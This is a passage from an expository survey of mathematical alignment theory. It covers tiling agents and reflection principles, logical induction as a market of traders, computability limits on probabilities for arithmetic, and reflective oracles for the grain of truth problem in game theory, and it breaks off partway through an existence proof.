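Adding to T the axioms that whatever T proves is true gives a stronger theory, and an agent can repeat this process. Let T₀ be ZFC, and form each Tₙ₊₁ from Tₙ in this way. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because step 3 now refers to a weaker theory. Each successor is one level lower, so after seven rewrites the agent is back at ZFC and cannot use the argument again.

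Logicians call axioms of this kind reflection principles, and they studied such sequences long before AI researchers did. In 1939 Turing started from a theory, added the statement that it is consistent, and repeated this through all the finite stages and into the infinite ordinals, which number the steps that come after infinitely many others. He showed that every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this test", where a program can carry out the test, has a proof just after the first infinite stage. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that repeatedly adding a stronger reflection principle eventually proves every truth of arithmetic. Neither result gives a practical way to discover truths, because each depends on choosing the right description of the infinite stages, and that description can already contain the fact one wants to prove.

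Philosophers have asked a similar question about people, namely whether someone who accepts a theory is implicitly committed to its reflection principle. Horsten's *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences* discusses this question, among others.

An agent that builds successors moves down the sequence that Turing and Feferman climbed. Starting at a higher stage does not remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent at the first infinite stage can choose a successor at any finite stage, but each later successor must then be at a lower stage until none remain.

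### Chains that never end

In 2013 Fallenstein constructed an infinite descending sequence of theories in which every theory proves only true statements and each establishes a limited form of trust in the next. The trust covers statements of the form "for every time t, the test for t succeeds", where a program can carry out each test. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" is such a test if the environment is computable.

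One way to build such a sequence is to count down from a number that exists only if ZFC is inconsistent. Let S₀ be PA, and let Sⱼ₊₁ be PA plus "Sⱼ is consistent". Let x be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, if there is one. Let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom "if x exists, Sₓ₋ₙ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, x does not exist, so all these axioms are true.

Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases:

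- If x does not exist, ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
- If x exists, PA can verify its value, so Tₙ₊₁ amounts to PA plus "Sₓ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent". But that theory is Sₓ₋ₙ, which is consistent by the axiom of Tₙ. (PA can check that x is not so small that the subscripts become negative.)

Consistency is enough for the limited form of trust. If a test failed but Tₙ₊₁ proved that every test succeeds, the failure would be provable in PA, and Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent.

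Another method, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory K for every agent. K has an extra symbol κ for an unspecified number and, for each formula φ, the axiom that if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1). Suppose an agent takes an action only if K proves that the action keeps the world safe for the next κ steps. A successor with the same rule acts only if K proves safety for κ steps from that point. The agent can conclude that the first κ − 1 of those steps are safe, and it directly checks the one step before the successor acts. Together these make κ steps, so the agent can approve the successor.

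K's theorems are true whatever number replaces κ, and the proof is by induction. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, and when κ is n + 1, they follow from the truth of the theorems for n. Every action the agents approve is therefore safe for any number of steps. A reader of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* worried that some agent in the chain would discover that κ is too small, but the reply was that no agent discovers anything about κ.

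Both methods have limits. The theories in the endless sequence fully trust their successors only about statements of one form. With parametric polymorphism, each agent proves safety for κ steps, and concluding that the world is safe forever requires an argument from outside K. Neither method covers goals such as "the button gets pressed eventually", though this restriction also avoids the procrastination paradox.

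Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related technique, model polymorphism, in the proof-checking system HOL4. Its parameter stands for a model (a mathematical structure in which the theory's statements are true) rather than a number. The technique requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried it on a self-updating program, according to a review quoted in Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

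In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver used a notion of assertibility to construct another endless chain. Weaver also noted that the problem becomes much easier if the successor is allowed to think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it can rewrite.

### A probability assignment that nearly describes itself

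Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced proof with probability in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the group developed it. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth. If such a language had a predicate for truth, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which could be neither true nor false.

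The group looked for a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P itself. P must be coherent, meaning that weight can be distributed over models so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that the obvious condition for self-knowledge is too strong. It would require that, for any rational numbers a and b, a < P(φ) < b exactly when P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

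No function P satisfies this condition, because it fails for a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the condition gives "P(G) < 1" probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then "P(G) < 1" also has probability 1, and the other half of the condition implies that P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

The solution is to drop the converse and require only that if a < P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". Now P(G) = 1 causes no contradiction. P assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", but also to "P(G) > 0.99", "P(G) > 0.999" and so on. Its description of itself is wrong by less than any positive number one can name. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns predicates that are exactly right about every sentence.

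The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists also use to prove that equilibria exist.

1. Fix a background theory and consider all coherent functions that give its theorems probability 1. They form a non-empty, convex and compact set, where compactness is a generalisation of being closed and bounded.
2. For each function P in the set, collect the functions Q that describe P correctly, meaning that Q assigns probability 1 to every true statement "a < P(φ) < b".
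3. The collection is non-empty, because one can take a model in which the symbol P stands for the actual function P and put all the weight on it. It is also convex.
4. If a sequence of functions P₁, P₂, … approaches P, and correct descriptions Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, then Q correctly describes P. When P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) from some point on.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to its own collection, so it correctly describes itself.

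The argument for step 4 would fail with the stronger condition, because the values Pₙ(φ) can all be less than b while their limit equals b. The weaker condition avoids this problem because it does not determine what probabilities P assigns to statements about such endpoints.

The proof shows that P exists but gives no way to compute it. P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the weaker condition, since that would lead to a contradiction. The result also falls short as an account of trust in a successor, because Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox arises for this system in almost the same form. Philosophers of logic have nevertheless engaged with the result. *How to express self-referential probability*, which cites the 2013 draft, develops a different approach in which a truth predicate expresses what an agent knows about its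 own probabilities.

### Whether proof is the right model

Bill Hibbard objected in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. He argued that even an agent that reasons by proof has to assume prior probabilities about its environment, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

Fallenstein and Soares had already granted that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expected self-improving systems to use it to reason about source code when very high confidence is needed. They also thought the difficulty did not depend on proofs, since the argument for putting off pressing the button requires only enough trust in a future self.

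Reviewers for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, pressed the objection in 2016. One thought the problem would probably not arise for probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence that people use. Soares agreed with most of this, and also expected that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. But Soares said the work was meant to understand reasoning that cannot work out all its own consequences, and that logic was the best available tool for stating claims about programs. Real systems will use heuristics, but a heuristic that approximates a method that does not work probably won't work well either.

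The reply gives a reason to study self-reference but little reason to expect this particular obstacle in a real system. A heuristic might not approximate any ideal proof-based agent, and people mostly trust themselves without having solved the problem. Another reviewer suggested adding enough reflection principles for any finite number of successors. Soares agreed that this would help in a sense, but thought it left the underlying problem unsolved.

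Some parts of a system may also not need to change. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's description of a research programme on tiling, suggested keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while the system it trains becomes very powerful. This could make safety easier to prove, but it would not cover a system that rewrites itself completely.

### Tiling without proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this observation to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in.

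In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. If the value of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that involves self-modification, another behaves the same way without it. Demski and colleagues found this theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust a later decision. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked that a tiling result allow for successors whose exact choices the agent cannot predict.

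Another version chooses each action separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars if both presses are green, 5 dollars if both are red, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press has less than a 1/3 chance of being green, it presses red. An agent with this problem would have a reason to modify itself.

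Demski and colleagues therefore assumed that such problems do not arise. They also assumed that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent knows it will follow the same decision rule later but does not know which action the rule will select. They proved that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The theorem also assumes that the agent expects a later choice to be at least as good as if it already knew which action was best, which they consider a rather strong assumption. They compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also relies on probabilities that refer to themselves, which the framework of Christiano and colleagues could handle, but not computably. Demski and colleagues hope to use logical inductors instead.

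*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption about later choices. If the agent underestimates the value of those choices by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The incentive to self-modify disappears in the limit if ε shrinks to zero as the agent learns, at a rate that holds for all its possible self-modifications at once. The result does not guarantee that any agent learns this well.

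## Probabilities for mathematical statements not yet proved

Thinking harder can remove logical uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer running a known program. If the input is the result of a coin toss that nobody saw, only an observation can reveal the output. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, anyone with enough time can work out the answer.

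Standard probability theory allows uncertainty about a coin toss but not about a digit of π, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then arithmetic proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7", so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual defence of the probability rules imposes the same requirement. Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But suppose someone who has never computed the digit charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is a 7. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 7 is certain to profit by buying the ticket. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't, so only a logically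 omniscient reasoner is safe.

### Earlier attempts

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker rules for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another weakening in 1967. One common idea is that a reasoner has to respect an implication only after proving it. This permits uncertainty about π but doesn't specify what to believe before the proof. For example, many mathematicians became more confident that there are infinitely many twin primes when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, but a rule about proved implications can't determine how much more confident they should have become.

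In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described what a reasoner with unlimited time should believe. Its probabilities should be coherent, meaning that they come from weights on the models of a theory. Gaifman also proposed that the probability that every number has some property should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it.

The philosopher Daniel Garber came to the subject through a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. If the evidence e already has probability 1, Bayes's rule gives P(h|e) = P(h), so e cannot support any new theory h. Yet physicists counted the anomaly as strong support for relativity. In 1983 Garber suggested that confidence rises in such cases because people learn that the theory implies the evidence. This implication is a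 logical fact, which a logically omniscient reasoner would already know.

By 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues had collected seventeen properties that good reasoning about logic should have, some of which conflict. For example, no computable method can approach beliefs that are coherent and also satisfy Gaifman's condition. They gave up Gaifman's condition and aimed directly for only two properties: the method should be computable, and nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against it in practice. Ten of the others followed from these two.

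### Beliefs as prices

In their framework, a reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market for sentences. A share in the sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. The definition has three ingredients:

- A deductive process is a program that outputs a growing list of proved sentences. Dₙ is the finite list on day n. It might contain, for example, every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
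- A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, and so on, where Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n.
- A trader is a strategy that specifies, for each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a time that grows at most polynomially with n.

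Traders may buy shares in sentences that the deductive process never settles, so the definition needs a way to value unsettled holdings. Call an assignment of true and false to all sentences a plausible world on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader's net worth in such a world is its cash plus one dollar for each share in a sentence that is true there. (A trader can sell shares it does not own, which then count against it.)

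A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence first appears in the deductive process on day 10, the trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50, which it reaches on day 9 in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 on, the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

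A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars.

The one restriction on traders is that the number of shares they order must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. A trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at any other price, when it is false. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

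### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction starts with prices that defeat a single trader and then combines all efficient traders into one.

1. On any given day a trader deals in finitely many sentences. If there are m of them, the possible price lists form an m-dimensional cube. Take any point in the cube and raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 and 1.
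2. This rule is a continuous map from the cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's theorem generalises, it leaves some price list unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what already costs a full dollar and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot make a profit in any world.
3. A program can search for a rational approximation to these prices, at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its gains over all days then add up to less than one dollar.
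4. To cover every trader, make a computable list of all the efficient ones. Give each trader k a version for every whole-number budget b, with its orders scaled down so that it never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world. Trader k starts on day k, so only finitely many traders are active at once.
5. Combine all these versions into one fund, with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ for trader k with budget b. The fund's total losses cannot exceed the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is 2 dollars.
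6. Each day, set prices against the fund as in steps 1 to 3.

If some efficient trader exploited this market, one of its budgeted versions would also exploit it. The fund would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains and could lose at most 2 dollars on everything else, so its own gains would be unlimited. But step 3 keeps the fund's gains below one dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

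### Learning theorems before their proofs

The criterion is stated only in terms of trading profits, but it also constrains the prices. Take a program that prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and suppose PA cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is easy to write down, and PA can prove it by running the program, but the program may be so slow that the proof of φₙ appears only on day 2ⁿ.

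Suppose a trader checks the price of φₙ on each day n. If the price is below 90 cents and the trader has no unsettled share, it buys one and holds it until the proof appears. The share is then worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader has gained more than 10 cents. It never has more than 90 cents at risk. If φₙ were below 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n, the trader could repeat this forever and its gains would have no limit. So from some day on, φₙ must cost at least 90 cents on day n, long before its proof appears.

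Two adjustments turn this into a legitimate trader. It buys a full share when the price is below 89 cents and a shrinking fraction of a share between 89 and 90, which makes its orders continuous. To stay efficient, it checks slowly in the background whether its last share has been settled, and waits for the check to finish before buying again. The adjustments change the conclusion only by lowering the threshold by a cent. The same argument works for 99 cents or 99.9, so the price of φₙ on day n approaches one dollar.

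*Logical Induction* compares the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the source of the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced theorems by intuition, often without proof. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before checking it. Similarly, a logical inductor over PA comes to assign high probability to PA being free of contradictions in practice. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches one dollar as n increases.

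### Other consequences

Most of the other properties have similar proofs, in which a trader would profit if the property failed.

| Suppose that | A trader could | Therefore |
|---|---|---|
| The price of φ keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 | Buy low and sell high | Every price converges |
| φ and ψ exclude each other, but "φ or ψ" stays cheaper than φ and ψ together | Buy "φ or ψ" and sell φ and ψ | The limit prices add up as probabilities should |
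| PA cannot refute φ, but its price sinks to zero | Buy one share below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on | The limit price of φ is above zero |
| One in ten of a sequence of unpredictable claims is true, but they keep costing less than 9 cents | Buy them, a limited number at a time | Their prices approach 10 cents |

The first two rows, together with the fact that theorems end up at one dollar, make the limit prices coherent in Gaifman's sense. Demski had already found a computable procedure with coherent limits in 2012, but coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. A reasoner could meet it and still give two incompatible claims probability 1 each until it worked out which was true.

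Logical inductors begin to respect such relationships earlier. Suppose there is a series of groups of seven sentences, and exactly three sentences in each group are true, but nobody can easily tell which. The probabilities that the inductor assigns to the seven sentences in a group will come to add up to about 3, even while each individual probability is still changing.

In the third row, the trader spends less than a dollar in total but collects more and more shares. If PA cannot prove φ either, the shares never pay out, but φ remains true in some plausible world, where the trader's net worth grows without limit. By a similar argument, the limit price of a sentence that PA cannot prove is below one dollar. This applies to the sentence "PA is consistent", although the market assigns a high probability to there being no contradiction within any length that a computable function can specify.

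The last row covers claims such as "this digit of π is a 7" for digits too far out for anyone to compute in time. The claims must be unpredictable, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite subset in which the fraction of true claims differs from one in ten. The market then prices each claim at about 10 cents until the deductive process settles it.

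Calibration needs more qualification. If the market prices a sequence of decidable claims at around 80 cents infinitely often, about 80% of those claims will be true, provided that the proportion of true claims converges. It may not converge. Suppose the first claim concerns one unpredictable digit, the next ten claims all concern a second digit, the next hundred a third, and so on. The right price for each claim is 50 cents. But after a group of a billion claims all come true, almost all the claims priced at 50 cents so far are true, and a later group can reverse this. The theorem guarantees only that the proportion of true claims keeps returning to about the proportion the price implies.

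### Prices about prices

The sentences in the market can refer to the market itself. One example is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were clearly above, they would sell. As n grows, the price on day n approaches 80 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. *Logical Induction* compares this to a friend who can scan your brain and asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you'll give this very claim a probability below 80%.

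A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later prices. Its current price for a sentence approaches the price it expects on a given later day, so in the limit it does not predict that further computation will move the price in a particular direction. Roughly, its current price for a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is at least 95 cents.

The trust has to be approximate because of paradoxical sentences, such as one equivalent to "my price next year will be below 50 cents". If next year's price is assumed to be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so the market prices it near zero. If the price is assumed only to be extremely close to 50 cents, the market prices the sentence at about 50 cents.

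The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from having comparable general trust in its future self. The trust here covers prices of sentences, but an agent that builds a successor also needs to trust the successor's choice of actions.

### What the theorems do not promise

All of these results concern what happens eventually. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with zeros, so the definition guarantees nothing about any particular day.

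There is also no computable bound on how long the price of each theorem takes to rise. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and any margin ε, a deadline after which the price of φ must exceed 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a margin whose deadline has passed with the price still too low. If φ is not a theorem, its limit price is below one dollar, so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always reveal whether φ is a theorem, which is impossible because no program can decide in general what PA proves.

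Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Every day it simulates a growing number of traders and finds prices by brute-force search. It also cannot focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision.

### Why the limit prices cannot be computable

Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning to use both probabilities that people could work with and a language rich enough for science. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

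The starting point is a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. Its language contains arithmetic and additional symbols for empirical facts. All its models share the ordinary natural numbers and differ only in the empirical facts. A probability function must give probability 1 to whatever is true in all the models, add the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements, and satisfy Gaifman's condition.

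Every truth of arithmetic holds in all these models, so it has probability 1, and every falsehood has probability 0. A formula of arithmetic that defined the probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, and Tarski's theorem rules that out. Being undefinable in arithmetic is a stronger condition than being uncomputable, since arithmetic can define many functions that no program computes.

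Gaifman and Snir knew this and required a definition only for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, which determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this restriction removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language.

They attribute the problem to Gaifman's condition. Suppose a probability function satisfies this condition and is otherwise required only to give probability 1 to whatever PA proves. If every number passes some mechanical test, PA proves this for each number separately, so "the first n numbers pass" has probability 1 for every n. Gaifman's condition then requires "every number passes" to have probability 1, even if PA cannot prove it. Repeating the argument for sentences with more and more quantifiers ("for every", "there is") shows that every arithmetical truth has probability 1, which brings back the conflict with Tarski's theorem.

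Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the condition. They require only that theorems of PA have probability 1 and that, when two sentences are provably incompatible, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. Some functions that meet these requirements are limit computable. One construction goes through all the sentences in order, accepts each one unless its negation follows from PA and the sentences already accepted, and gives the accepted sentences probability 1. Mixtures of such functions can assign probabilities between 0 and 1 and can be updated on evidence.

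No computable function meets even these weaker requirements. If a program could calculate the probabilities, it could go through the sentences and choose each one or its negation, keeping the probability of the conjunction of its choices above zero. The choices would be consistent with PA and would settle every sentence. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can produce such a list.

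Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical induction, but their results explain where it fits:

- The prices on any particular day are computable. They escape the theorem because they do not meet its requirements. A theorem that the market has not yet learned may still cost 30 cents.
- The limit prices do meet the requirements, so they cannot be computable. They are limit computable, with the daily prices as the guesses. This is as close to computable as the 2026 theorem allows.
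- The limit prices violate Gaifman's condition. For each n, PA proves that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction, so each of these sentences has a limit price of one dollar. "PA is consistent" is the general statement that covers them all, and its limit price is lower.

Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities useless in practice because one never knows how close the current guess is. "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile," they write. Statisticians also rely on results about very large samples, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks.

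This objection applies to the limit prices of a logical inductor, and the lack of computable deadlines supports it. It is weaker against the daily prices, because a logical inductor can also anticipate theorems before they are proved. A program that gave every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof would eventually be right about every theorem too, but it would never anticipate one. Still, no one can say on which day a logical inductor will start to do better than such a program.

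### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but does not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory for agents that make decisions. The agent faces a long series of them, which may include bets on digits of π or games against other agents. A hypothesis recommends options and predicts the rewards for taking them. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those that predict high rewards and whose recommendations deliver them.

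The agent therefore doesn't have to work out what would follow if it acted differently. When it repeatedly faces Demski and Garrabrant's choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, one hypothesis pairs a recommendation to take the ten with a prediction that the agent will receive ten dollars. Whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, it receives the ten dollars, so it has a reason to follow the recommendation. But the agent must keep experimenting, so this approach is a poor fit for decisions where a single mistake would be disastrous.

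Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result about the range of outcomes that repeated play can sustain. Their theorem describes the strategies that agents of this kind can converge to when they play one another.

### Refereeing and use

Papers on both theories have passed refereeing at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference for computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers. The 2017 proceedings contain a short account of logical induction, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, and the 2023 proceedings contain the paper on bounded inductive rationality. The 2017 paper omits the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the longer 2016 paper.

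Use outside alignment looks limited. Oesterheld and Conitzer, at Carnegie Mellon University, brought the ideas into game theory, but their co-author Demski was at MIRI. Mercier and colleagues come from the philosophical tradition of Putnam and Gaifman, and end by asking for a computable probability function that "learns *logically*". They suggest looking at probabilities over worlds that may be inconsistent, or requiring only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Logical induction uses such possibly inconsistent worlds, since its "plausible worlds" can contain contradictions that nobody has yet found.

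## Players who must predict one another

A limited reasoner must guess, among other things, what other reasoners will choose, and they may be guessing about it in turn. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, but the definition does not explain how players come to predict each other correctly. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave an explanation based on learning.

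Kalai and Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees every move, and has a prior over the others' strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities for the moves, after every possible history. The players update by Bayes's rule and always play a best response to their current expectations. The priors contain a grain of truth if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, under this condition, play eventually comes as close as one likes to an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

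The grain of truth can be tiny. Suppose a player gives prior probability 1/1000 to the opponent's true strategy, which never randomises. The probabilities the player gives to the opponent's actual moves must then have a product of at least 1/1000, however long the game lasts. Since 0.9⁶⁶ is less than 1/1000, the player must give the actual move a probability above 90% in all but at most 65 rounds.

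### Why rich priors looked impossible

A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the other players' actual strategies, which are themselves best responses to those players' priors. The grain of truth problem is therefore to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to priors over that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. For any prior over these strategies, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also in the set. If one adds tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, best responses can fall outside the set.

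The set of all computable strategies is also too small, because the best response to a prior that covers all of them is not computable and so falls outside the set. AIXI, for example, considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second AIXI. The set of all strategies is too large, because it is uncountable and no prior can give every member positive probability.

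Game theorists also proved impossibility theorems. A good test case is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Row wins a point if the coins match, and Column wins a point if they differ. At the only equilibrium both players choose each side with probability 1/2. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, for repeated games like this one, no set of strategies has all of these properties:

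- The players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of two moves, give another strategy in the set.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Every player always has an approximately best response in the set.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young added a small random real number to each payoff in matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and the random amounts destroy exact ties with probability one, so the players stop randomising. Then either they fail to predict each other, or a player who can predict the opponent's next move fails to exploit it. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth,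 Hutter and colleagues, 2024), it took 22 years from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to find the first non-trivial set of strategies with a grain of truth.

### An oracle that may flip a coin

The solution came from *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), which addressed the slightly different question of how a program could treat other players as an ordinary part of its environment, whereas game theory lists them separately from everything else.

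Suppose Row and Column each choose heads or tails. Row wins if the choices match, and Column wins if they differ. Both are deterministic programs that know each other's code and can work out what the other will do. If Row plays heads, Column foresees this and plays tails, so Row should have played tails. The same problem arises for every pair of fixed moves, because the loser should always have made the other move. The programs also cannot predict each other simply by running each other's code. Even a device that solved the halting problem would only let them predict ordinary programs, not programs that have the same device.

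A reflective oracle is a device that takes a program M and a rational number p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M can flip coins and can query the same oracle. If M is certain to output either 0 or 1, the oracle must follow three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is no.
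- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

The third rule deals with paradoxes. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the right answer would be no, and if it always answered no, the right answer would be yes. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and both answers are allowed. No other probability works. If the oracle answered yes less than half the time, for instance, the program would output 1 more than half the time, and the first rule would require the oracle to answer yes every time.

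In matching pennies, Row should play heads if Column plays heads with probability greater than 1/2. Row can therefore ask the oracle whether this is so, and play heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Column asks the same question about Row and does the reverse. If Column played heads with probability above 1/2, Row would always play heads, so Column would always play tails, a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 fails in the same way. Column must therefore play heads exactly half the time, and so must Row, since otherwise Column's move would be certain. This is the game's equilibrium, and its randomness comes from the oracle's coin flips.

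The general method works for any agent with two actions, 0 and 1. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let u₀ and u₁ be the expected payoffs of the two actions. The agent uses a helper program that simulates the environment with each action in turn and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent can choose an action with one query about the helper program. An agent with more actions can compare them one at a time.

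Such an agent randomises only between actions that are equally good, so its strategy is always a best response. If all the players are such agents, they play a Nash equilibrium. They treat the other players' moves as fixed when they compare their own actions, so in the prisoner's dilemma they defect even against exact copies, whereas two FairBots cooperate.

### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

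1. Make two tables. One gives, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The other gives, for every program, a value that is supposed to be the probability that it outputs 1. All such pairs of tables together form a convex and compact set.
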